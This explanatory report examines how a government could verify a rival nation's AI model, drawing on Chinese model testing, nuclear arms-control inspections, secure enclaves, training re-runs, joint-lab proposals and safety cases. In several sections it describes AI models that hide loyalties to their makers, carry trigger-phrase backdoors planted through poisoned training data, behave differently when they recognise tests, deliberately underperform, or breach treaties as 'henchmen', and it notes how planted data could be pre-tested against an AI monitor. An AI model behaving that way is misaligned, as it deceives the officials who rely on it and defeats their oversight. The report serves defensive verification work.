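Critics say the Chinese tests enforce censorship, and the first group of risks largely proves them right. A model that accurately described the 1989 Tiananmen massacre could lose marks for harming the national image. Chinese approval may even be a warning to a foreign ministry, because it suggests that the developer has already adjusted the model's answers to satisfy a government.

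Some risks on the list are not political. CSET's translators noted of an earlier version of the requirements, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that other countries also worry about biased algorithms, leaks of personal data and copyright. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that Chinese regulators first built their system of registration and testing to control information, then used it for other purposes, such as rules for companion chatbots. He thinks the system has not dramatically slowed innovation, and that the United States should reject the parts that conflict with free speech but could learn from its registration and testing methods.

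Sheehan is right that a government can separate the procedure from the questions. It still has to decide which answers are acceptable, as CAISI did when it measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese narratives. But an American company can ignore CAISI's findings and keep using DeepSeek, while a Chinese company that fails its assessment can't launch. A government that wants its test to be credible abroad could publish some questions with the answers it expects, so outsiders can judge whether it is testing for accuracy or obedience.

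Critics also suspect that such tests protect domestic companies. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register, and conclude that China uses the system partly as industrial policy. The subsidy shows that officials want local companies to pass, though not that the tests are unfair to foreigners. MacCarthy raises a similar suspicion that the United States might ban Chinese models to protect its AI companies, much as its high tariffs protect its carmakers from Chinese electric cars.

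The usual reply is that a security concern can be genuine even when acting on it is profitable. One way to check is to see whether a government applies the same test to its own suppliers. The Joint Research Centre includes European models in its study, so if it published the results, readers could see whether a French model was treated more gently than a non-European one with the same faults. MacCarthy goes further and proposes that a neutral body set standards for every country's models, with approved auditors issuing certificates. These would cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, on which governments can agree more easily than on history, but not whether an AI adviser favours its supplier.

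When the concern is hidden loyalties, it may not be reasonable to treat foreign and domestic models equally. A government has more cause to fear a hidden loyalty in a rival's model than in one from a company under its own laws, so it could fairly reject the first and accept the second even if they scored the same. It should then say that it rejected the model because of its origin. If it cites a backdoor that nobody has found, other governments will suspect protectionism and have less reason to believe it when it does find one.

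## Nuclear inspections and proposals for joint AI testing

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile plants. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had just banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Researchers who want rival states to be able to check each other's AI systems often start from inspections like these, which let two countries that distrusted each other learn a good deal about each other's equipment.

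### Two missiles in similar canisters

The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk in the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, explains that the missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, so the inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

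Up to 30 Americans watched the plant's gate day and night but could not go inside. They measured railcars large enough to hold a banned missile, and from 1990 they could X-ray those railcars with CargoScan, a machine that measured the missile's second stage. Eight times a year they could pick a missile at random and have its canister opened. The Soviets would therefore have risked exposure every time they hid an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

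The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about its safety, its operating procedures and the storage of its magnetic tapes. In March they took three missiles away without letting the Americans X-ray them, although they opened one canister. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American secretary of state protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk before agreeing on technical changes. The worry about the tapes may well have been sincere, since a stored X-ray image can show much more than the length of one stage.

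At missile bases, the inspectors counted neutrons instead. The three warheads on an SS-20 gave off a different pattern of neutrons from the single warhead on an SS-25. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team took benchmark readings at two Soviet bases in 1989, and Soviet escorts confirmed them. If a later reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, regardless of the readings.

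*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties have no known major failures, though this finding cannot account for cheating that nobody discovered. Weaker systems did fail, most notably when international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared and missed undeclared ones.

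These inspectors did not have to consider whether a missile would change under inspection. An SS-20 has three warheads whether or not it is being inspected, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* argues that a missile gives off a signal that outsiders can measure, while a model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether it will obey an order.

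### A green light that both sides can believe

Inspectors can count neutrons outside a canister without learning much about how the warhead inside works, but a measurement detailed enough to confirm that the warhead is genuine before its owner dismantles it would reveal secrets of its design. Since the early 1990s, engineers have therefore tried to build information barriers, devices that take the detailed measurement internally and display only "pass" or "fail".

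Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built one that compares an object's gamma rays with those from a trusted warhead. It sorts the rays by energy into 12 groups and calculates

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

where *T*ᵢ is the count in group *i* for the trusted warhead and *M*ᵢ is the count for the object under inspection. If the trusted count is 10,000, a measured count of 10,100 adds 1 to the total and a count of 11,000 adds 100. The two governments agree beforehand how large a total they will accept, and the inspector learns only whether the object stayed below it.

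The host, who owns the warhead, must be confident that such a device leaks nothing secret, and the inspector must be confident that its light depends on the warhead and not on a hidden switch. Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) describes a visit by Russian inspectors to the United States in the early 2000s. The Americans showed them a green light as confirmation that some weapon components were real, and one of the Russians remarked that it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. His objection was reasonable, because the Americans had built the machine and controlled the room. Kütt and Glaser concluded that after thirty years of research no device had satisfied both sides at once.

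Part of the difficulty is that each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose that the two sides design it together and the host then approves several identical copies. The inspectors choose one copy at random to use and take at least one other home to dismantle. If there are ten copies and the inspectors dismantle one, the host does best to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspectors will use a rigged copy and dismantle a clean one. If they dismantle five, the host's chance is at most 10%, however many it rigs. MacArthur and his co-authors caution that the practicalities of random selection are not well understood.

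Kütt and Glaser's own answer was to build their device around a very simple computer, the Apple IIe, whose 1970s processor has about 4,200 transistors. Researchers have mapped all of them, and the chip was designed before anyone had thought of this kind of warhead inspection, so its designers could not have planned to cheat at one. The prototype detects subtle differences between radioactive sources in two or three minutes, though Kütt and Glaser tested it on laboratory sources, not warheads.

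### Confirming that it is the same model

Most proposals for inspecting AI are meant to enforce limits on what states develop, so much of what they propose is about finding secret data centres. A state that wants to rely on a rival's model doesn't need to look for those, but it does need to know whether the supplier produced the model in the way it claims and whether the model has the properties it should have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate questions.

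Before either question comes the matter of which model the state is dealing with. Comparing digital fingerprints settles this for a downloaded copy. It is harder if the supplier will let officials use the model but not copy its weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method for this case, which would work roughly as follows:

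1. Both governments read and approve the test program. The supplier makes sure that it will not copy the weights, and the receiving state makes sure that it will report the true score.
2. The supplier loads its weights into a secure enclave, and the receiving state loads its questions. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
3. The enclave computes a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights and the code that runs them. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one weight would change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one.
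4. The chip signs the hash with a secret key stored inside it, and the program releases the score.
5. When the model later advises the ministry, the chips running it compute and sign the hash again. If the two hashes match, the ministry is consulting the model it tested.

The inspectors who read Huawei's code spent years trying to match it to the software in British networks. Comparing hashes would settle the equivalent question for a sealed model almost at once. But both sides have to trust the enclave, as with the information barriers in nuclear inspections. The supplier has to believe that its weights can't get out, and the receiving state has to believe that the signature is genuine. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could sign whatever hash the ministry expected.

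Scher and Thiergart considered the method nearly solved in principle and estimated in 2024 that it would take one to four years to make ready. They were less sure about the hardware. Nvidia's enclaves then worked on only one chip at a time, while large models need many, and Nvidia had not designed them to withstand advanced physical attacks. If existing chips had flaws that nobody could repair, even this simple guarantee could take multiple years.

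Suppliers also often change a model between an outside test and its release, which would change the hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a secure record of every version might show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. That would do little to reassure the officials with the treaty adviser, because a small change can add a hidden behaviour. Researchers planted most of those in the auditing experiments with brief further training.

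### Re-running parts of the training

A matching hash does not show how the supplier made the model. To check that, inspectors could repeat some of the training. The supplier would save a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between snapshots. It would give the inspectors hashes of everything before they chose what to check. The inspectors would then load one snapshot, train it on the declared data with the declared code, and check whether the result matched the next snapshot. The last snapshot would have to match the weights that the ministry uses.

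Because the hashes fix the records in advance, the supplier can't invent records to suit whichever part the inspectors pick. The inspectors also don't have to repeat all of the training. Re-running 50 of 1,000 stretches takes about 5% of the original computing. But if the supplier lied about ten stretches, a random 50 would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. If it lied about one, the chance is 5%. The inspectors should therefore always include the final stretches, where a supplier could most easily add a behaviour to an otherwise ordinary model.

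They would need somewhere to do this work. The supplier won't send its training data to a rival's computers, and the inspectors have little reason to believe results from the supplier's computers. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the governments build and guard together. It also suggests encrypting a new model with two keys, one from each government, so that the supplier cannot use its own model until the inspectors have finished and released their key. This would give the supplier a strong reason to cooperate, but a government seems very unlikely to accept it for a model that its armed forces were waiting for.

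Technical problems also remain. The same calculation can round differently on different chips, and changing even one digit changes the hash. Inspectors must either force the arithmetic to come out identically or accept a near match, which leaves the supplier some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues also say that no one has solved the problem of detecting code and data that a supplier has designed to fool a partial re-run. They expect that states could get around checks based on chips or attached devices until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

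Even a perfect re-run of the training confirms only that the supplier told the truth about its data. Suppose the declared data includes 3,000 examples of treaty advice that leave out whatever would embarrass the supplier's government. Re-running the training on that data would reproduce the weights exactly. A person, or an AI monitor like the one in the auditing experiments, would still have to read the data and notice the omissions.

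### Whether the model will serve honestly

A government might want to make three claims about a rival's model, and the evidence for them is far from equal.

| Claim | What would support it | Estimated readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the model we tested | Matching hashes | Now, for a state with its own copy; one to four years from 2024 for a sealed one (Scher and Thiergart) | Chips may not withstand an attack by a state |
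| It was trained as declared | Re-running parts of the training | Not today; probably after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | A supplier might design data or code to fool the check |
| It will serve us honestly | Tests, audits and evidence from the supplier's staff, all partial | No estimate | Tests cannot establish what a model will tend to do |

The first two claims could both be true of the treaty adviser, and it could still leave the spare missiles out of its brief. If its bias depends on a trigger phrase, the hash will be the same whether or not the phrase appears, because the phrase doesn't change the weights.

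Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on current tests to show that a model follows agreed principles. Such tests can't assess a model's propensity, which is what it tends to do rather than what it can do, and the developer may have corrupted them. Scher and Thiergart also think it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model did not deliberately underperform. A secure enclave would guarantee only that the result the state received was authentic, and would not fix these problems with the tests.

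People may know things that no test can reveal. Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues recommend rely on such knowledge: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying. An engineer could report an order to favour the supplier's government, which would be direct evidence of intent. These methods are also the closest to ready because they need no new technology. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about whistleblowers in secret government projects, because a state can choose loyal staff, keep the secret from everyone else and threaten people's families. Staff may also not know enough to reveal intent; the Crypto AG engineers who found the weaknesses could not have told an interviewer about the CIA's part in them.

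### What an inspection gives away

In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode to argue that evidence of compliance tends to reveal secrets as well.

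Daley expects the problem to be worse with AI. An inspector checking whether a cluster of chips did only what its owner declared may also learn how quickly the owner can assemble computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better analysis lets the inspector extract more evidence of compliance, but also more secrets, from the same records. The host then restricts the records, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of an agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Daley considers it still a matter of conjecture whether anyone can separate the evidence from the secrets when the inspector is a hostile state.

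Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, raise a similar concern that inspectors in data centres might notice what security systems the owner has installed. They point to the Open Skies Treaty as a partial answer. It let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so the host knew beforehand how much the visitors could see. An equivalent for AI would be a test program that can report only a score.

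The receiving state also has secrets to protect. If the supplier saw the test questions, its negotiators would learn from one about spare missiles that the officials had noticed the gap in the treaty. An enclave can hide the questions, but then the supplier can't be sure what they are for. A test presented as a measure of honesty might be an attempt to extract what the model knows about the supplier's own forces. A state that holds the weights avoids this dispute because it can ask the model anything in private, which is a good reason to prefer a downloaded copy to a sealed one.

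### Tools that may themselves be rigged

Any device that both governments rely on is an attractive target for sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state helping to develop such tools could insert a "verification backdoor" that lets it fake compliance later. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. The enclave has the same problem because the chip that signs the hash comes from a company in a particular country. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, so it would be unlikely to accept an Nvidia chip's signature as proof.

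One reply is to publish the designs and pay outsiders to find faults in them. Aarne and Petrie think very suspicious states may want more, and suggest that rivals design the device together from the start and justify each choice to one another. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own security processor. Every instruction would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would then be useless unless the other had the same backdoor. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs.

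A factory can deviate from a good design. Aarne and Petrie propose taking one in every thousand finished devices for detailed testing and imaging. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 rigged devices, this would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That would help deter a state that needs thousands of rigged chips to train a forbidden model in secret. But it would barely protect an enclave, because Aarne and Petrie say a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a model, and the chance of sampling that device is 0.1%.

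The most advanced chips are also too intricate to check after manufacture. Harack and colleagues note that the techniques that might reveal a chip's whole structure would destroy it. They put more hope in separate devices attached to the cables between chips, which would record hashes of the data passing through. Older factories could make these devices, governments could inspect them more easily, and a determined effort might produce them within months. Kütt and Glaser chose a 1970s processor for much the same reason. Such a processor can't run a large AI model, but the device that both sides have to trust can be far simpler than the hardware that does.

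Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of technical cooperation between rivals, asking whether each would advance dangerous abilities, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. They judged that researching verification tools and writing common protocols were less risky than building shared infrastructure or testing models together. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. By this ranking, American and Chinese engineers could reasonably start work on an enclave well before their governments agreed to any of the plans for a shared model that would depend on one.

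The test questions need checking as well as the hardware. Harack and colleagues suggest using public tests, which both sides can read, to check what a secret test measures. If a secret test is meant to measure hacking ability, for example, the two governments could run it on several models that the public tests have ranked and see whether it ranks them the same way. This could work for hacking because both governments can recognise a successful attack. For treaty advice, they would first have to agree on which model gave good advice, and each would judge it from its own side of the negotiation.

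## Proposals for the United States and China to share a model

A government that helps train a model can watch what goes into it, instead of trying to reconstruct that from the finished file. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) that the United States and China should found a laboratory together and make it the best in the world. It would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI spending into it. Their earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), suggests an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal control.

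The laboratory would train one base model and then train it further into two versions, each adapted to one country's politics and values. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a state that can run only a few copies.

Goldstein and Salib also consider having each country simply promise to give the other its best model. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and the country that supplies it can keep using it. They reject the idea because a country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. Neither article covers the possibility of a first-rate copy that secretly serves its maker.

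### What the partners could check

The proposal doesn't specify who could read what inside the laboratory. But if the two companies merged their staff and intellectual property, engineers from both countries would presumably work with the training data, code and records. They would then have access to the base model that a receiving state usually lacks. Each government could also fingerprint every snapshot during training, keep its own copy of the result and confirm that both had the same file.

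Sabotage would still be possible. Suppose the base model learns from a billion documents, and an engineer from one side slips in 1,000 that teach it to overlook missiles in storage. If the other side's staff read a random 100,000 documents, they have about a 10% chance of finding even one of the planted ones. An AI monitor could read everything, but the engineer might have tested the planted documents on the same monitor first. A state that already has a good model of its own would therefore take on a new risk by joining, because its rival's engineers would be working at its supplier.

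The harder questions arise when the shared model is trained further into separate American and Chinese versions. If only Americans train the American version, officials in Washington don't have to trust Chinese engineers at that stage, but China cannot see what the Americans add. China may accept this if the American version only drafts letters, but would object if it planned naval patrols. If mixed teams train both versions, each side sees everything, but engineers from each country also get a last chance to tamper with the version the other country's officials will use. Goldstein and Salib do not say which arrangement they intend.

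A common base model would make later inspection easier. If China handed over its version, American auditors could compare it with the base model they already held, and interpretability tools have generally worked best when auditors can make such a comparison. But the two versions would be poor checks on each other. If the base model tends to miss a loophole in a missile treaty, both versions will probably miss it, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the treaty is sound.

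### Why a supplier would share or refuse

Goldstein and Salib appeal to self-interest. In their earlier article, they imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner with half a mile left whose rival is still at the starting line may sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line should call the race off. They argue that countries that are close in the AI race should likewise cooperate, because each might otherwise lose, and a country that fears permanent defeat may attack first.

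By the same logic, a country with a long lead has less reason to share, and Washington believes it leads. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in chips. He also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anthropic also argues for keeping America ahead, and credits chip export controls with holding Chinese laboratories back. It competes with those laboratories, so it would gain from the policy.

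*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says an American-led project is unlikely to invite adversaries to join, and suggests reassuring them through monitoring instead. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise negotiators to leave access to American models out of the talks.

A receiving state can't infer that its copy of a model is sound from the supplier's good motive for sharing it, because even a sincere supplier has a reason to tamper. If the United States gave China a copy to ease China's fear of falling behind, a copy subtly altered to serve American interests would ease that fear just as well and would also keep the United States ahead.

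Rivals have some precedent for building things together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests. But the two countries collaborated only on verification, and each continued to make its own nuclear weapons. The experiment is therefore a better precedent for shared inspection tools than for a shared model.

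### Publishing how each model is trained

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, proposes keeping the models under separate control but making their training transparent. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a policy through a year-by-year story. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

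Total research transparency is the rule that matters most to a receiving state. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the plan with five others, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (*First look*, 2026).

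Auditors would back this up. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would first trace an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres. Each country would send auditors to the other's centres to check that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. Other auditors would watch the chip factories. The equipment would take another year or two to develop. It would need to be robust, since Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks.

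In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains how the plan would address hidden biases. Suppose a researcher finds that Claude favours Anthropic. Anyone could then look up how Anthropic trained Claude and judge whether the company had put the bias there deliberately. Kokotajlo expects many unclear cases. He compares the training records to food labels, which don't prove that a food is healthy but are better than the manufacturer's word. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen had no such records for the Chinese models whose code they tested.

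However, the plan would lock some of the training data, along with the weights, inside the data centres, where no person could read it directly. That data could include a few thousand examples that taught the model to favour its maker's government. An AI system might search the locked data and report what it found, but both governments would then have to trust that system.

### A copy without a history, or a history without a copy

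Under Plan A, a ministry using a rival's model could read how the company had trained it but could not hold the weights, which is nearly the reverse of downloading an open-weight model today.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who sees the training | What a state still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished copy | Supplier and receiving state | Supplier | How the supplier made the model |
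| Joint laboratory | Both countries have the base model | Both for the base model; unclear for the two versions | The partner's engineers; that the partner has no better model in secret |
| Plan A | The company that trained the model | Almost anyone, except for the locked data | The locked data; that the model answering is the one in the records |

Other countries would join Plan A as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth AI creates in exchange for following the rules. They could also read the published research, so French officials, for example, could look into how Alibaba had trained Qwen.

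But they would probably lose the option of running the best models themselves. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, points out that the plan bans further advanced open-weight models. Ukraine wants models that no foreign provider can switch off, and the ban would leave it dependent on foreign providers for the best ones. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban.

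The review also objects that governments could read most of what people ask AI systems, because the plan exempts only a limited amount of use from record-keeping. This would matter a great deal to officials whose questions reveal which concessions they are ready to make. The same author answered that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan could exempt much more use.

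### Would the two governments agree?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies would dislike publishing their methods, but that the American and Chinese governments could make them do it. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two countries can fear the same danger and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who may inspect facilities linked to the military. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project concedes that the plan will never happen exactly as written but defends the planning as useful.

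The actual talks are far more modest. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would start regular discussions. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, they also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. The same article says that experts do not expect them to discuss technological cooperation and that President Trump does not want to share the American lead.

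China may not want the deal either. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that a rising power about eight months behind would accept such intrusive inspections to avoid defeat. The plan's author granted that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up, but thought that the United States would then want the deal more. The side that is behind generally has more reason to want a deal, but it usually also has less to share.

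If the two countries did agree, they would still need a way to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to learn on the job in 2031, and American regulators think it dangerous. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until both countries ban it. The review argues that states sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way. A dispute about bias could easily lead to the same kind of bargaining and threats. If the records showed that a company had trained its model to give Beijing's official answers on Taiwan, American officials would call that bias, while Chinese officials would say the company was obeying the law. The author replied that the project would welcome a better procedure, and that openness would be an improvement even without one.

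### Leaks, experts and withdrawal

Open research also helps people outside the deal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers might publish a method for producing superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted only researchers with security clearance to see advanced work. One of the plan's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter limits if they became politically possible. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret.

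Inspection can also leak a model's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues warn that some verification methods could reveal properties of a model that nobody knew about, which might help a rival more than the model's owner. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the joint laboratory's researchers because they want both countries to advance together. A government that wants to stay ahead would see such leaks as a drawback.

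Kokotajlo expects academics, nonprofits and rival companies to study the published records, so a regulator with few specialists could learn from their arguments. That should work for a bias that interests many people, but few outsiders would check whether a model favoured one side in a border dispute between two small states. If full publication were impossible, Kokotajlo would settle for independent auditors who could see the underlying records. He likes this less because everyone else would have to trust the auditors' honesty, and the auditors could not discuss what they saw with outside experts.

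Either arrangement could also collapse. Alexander notes that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. In that case, Plan A proposes destroying the computing capacity that each country has built since the deal began. Each country could hold an off switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the centres could be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a war.

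The review objects that this puts each economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but experts would probably disagree about whether a country had begun a forbidden AI project, so one side might pull the switch by mistake or to gain some unrelated advantage.

If the joint laboratory closed, each country could keep running the version it had, and would lose only later releases and the ability to see how they were made. If Plan A collapsed, however, a ministry that had been consulting a rival's model remotely could lose access the same day.

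### Agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state design its AI agents to follow orders except where an order would breach a named treaty. This would not require rivals to share a model. The paper describes the risk of "henchmen", agents that break a treaty for their government's benefit without instructions. Other states could not easily tell this from a deliberate breach by the government, so a government that meant to comply would struggle to prove its intent.

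In one possible design, the agent checks its plan in its written reasoning before it acts. It looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach and interprets them. If the text is unclear, it may consult other sources, such as a tribunal's rulings. It then estimates how likely a breach is, and refuses to act if the risk is above an agreed limit. Models already handle some legal work well. In a 2025 international law competition, judges gave anonymous AI-written briefs average to superior scores, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the way the briefs were organised.

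To help China confirm that American agents work this way, the United States could publish the treaty and the agents' standing instructions. But *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that China would still have to verify that the agents run with them and continue to do so. A secure enclave could sign a fingerprint of the weights and instructions together. That would cover the agents the United States had declared, but not others that a different department might be running without the treaty.

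A fingerprint also can't show that the agent obeys the treaty. Chinese testers could order it to breach the treaty, but it might refuse only because it recognised the test. They couldn't rely on its written reasoning either. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary international law. When the scholars pressed the models on how they had reached their own answers, it became clear that the models had not used that method.

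China would be in a weaker position than a state with a downloaded copy, because the United States would be very unlikely to hand over its military agents for study. Training records like those in Plan A could at least show whether the United States had taught the agents to follow the treaty.

A simple rule would be the easiest place to start. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. An agent could follow such a rule by refusing to launch a major operation on its own. A missile treaty is harder because an agent that follows the text will also allow whatever the text omits. If the treaty allows 200 launchers and does not mention storage, an agent ordered to stockpile 400 spare missiles would have no reason under the treaty to refuse.

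## Standards a receiving government could set

A government can set its own terms for using a rival's model without a treaty or a joint laboratory. Before anyone tests the model, the government can write down what evidence would be enough and what would change its mind. The timing matters because officials who have already seen the results can usually find a reason to accept or dismiss them.

Industries in which failures kill people already do something similar, by writing what engineers call a safety case.

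### Safety cases in nuclear power and aviation

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In a safety case, a plant's operator makes a claim, such as "the reactor will keep cooling if the power fails", and gives evidence for it, such as 500 trials in which the backup generators started every time. The operator must also give the argument, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument is that the trials resembled a real power cut.

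Engineers then look for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the argument even if the evidence is accurate. For example, 500 successful trials are poor evidence of how a system will perform in winter if they all took place in summer and the fuel thickens in the cold.

A safety case can also fail badly. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the military had paid the manufacturer to write it, without any help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. It left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the one that killed the crew. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London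 Review of Books, quotes his finding that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

A ministry could repeat either mistake with an AI adviser, by accepting the supplier's own account of the model or by relying on two good years. Haddon-Cave recommended writing short safety cases in-house, with the people who use the equipment, and looking for reasons why it might be dangerous. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now asks for much the same. Under its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, the operator owns the case even if contractors do some of the work, and must be able to understand that work and identify the case's weaknesses. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the guide replaces two earlier guides that were more complicated.

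Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted the idea of safety cases for their models. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers argue for a model's safety mainly from tests of the finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. A receiving state can hardly avoid this weakness, because the supplier made those decisions in private.

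### A case for one claim about loyalty

The claim "This system's advice does not favour its supplier" is too vague to test. The officials with the treaty adviser could replace it with the narrower claim that, when the model reviews a draft missile treaty, it is no more likely to miss a flaw that helps the supplier's country than one that helps their own.

To test whether an AI adviser favors its supplier's country, officials could write 600 varied imaginary treaties, each with one serious flaw. The flaw would help the supplier's country in half of them and the officials' own country in the other half, and the flaws in both halves would be about equally hard to find. Suppose a fair adviser would miss 10% of the flaws in each half, while a disloyal one would miss 20% of those that help its supplier and 10% of the rest. If the officials reject any adviser that misses at least 15 more flaws in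 the supplier's half than in their own, they have about a 2% chance of rejecting the fair adviser and a 4% chance of accepting the disloyal one. Lowering the limit to 10 raises the chance of rejecting the fair adviser to about 10%, but cuts the chance of accepting the disloyal one to about 1%.

For a treaty, most ministries would probably choose the lower limit. Cen and Alur recommend setting such error rates first, because the rates determine how much evidence the audit needs. With only 50 treaties in each half, no limit would keep both error rates below 20%.

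A good result supports only part of the case, as this table shows.

| What the state needs to establish | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are using the model they tested | Matching digital fingerprints | An update since the test |
| On test treaties, it overlooks flaws on both sides equally often | The 600 treaties | The model recognises that the treaties are imaginary |
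| It will treat the real treaty the same way | Realistic drafts; a white-box audit | A trigger phrase in the real draft |
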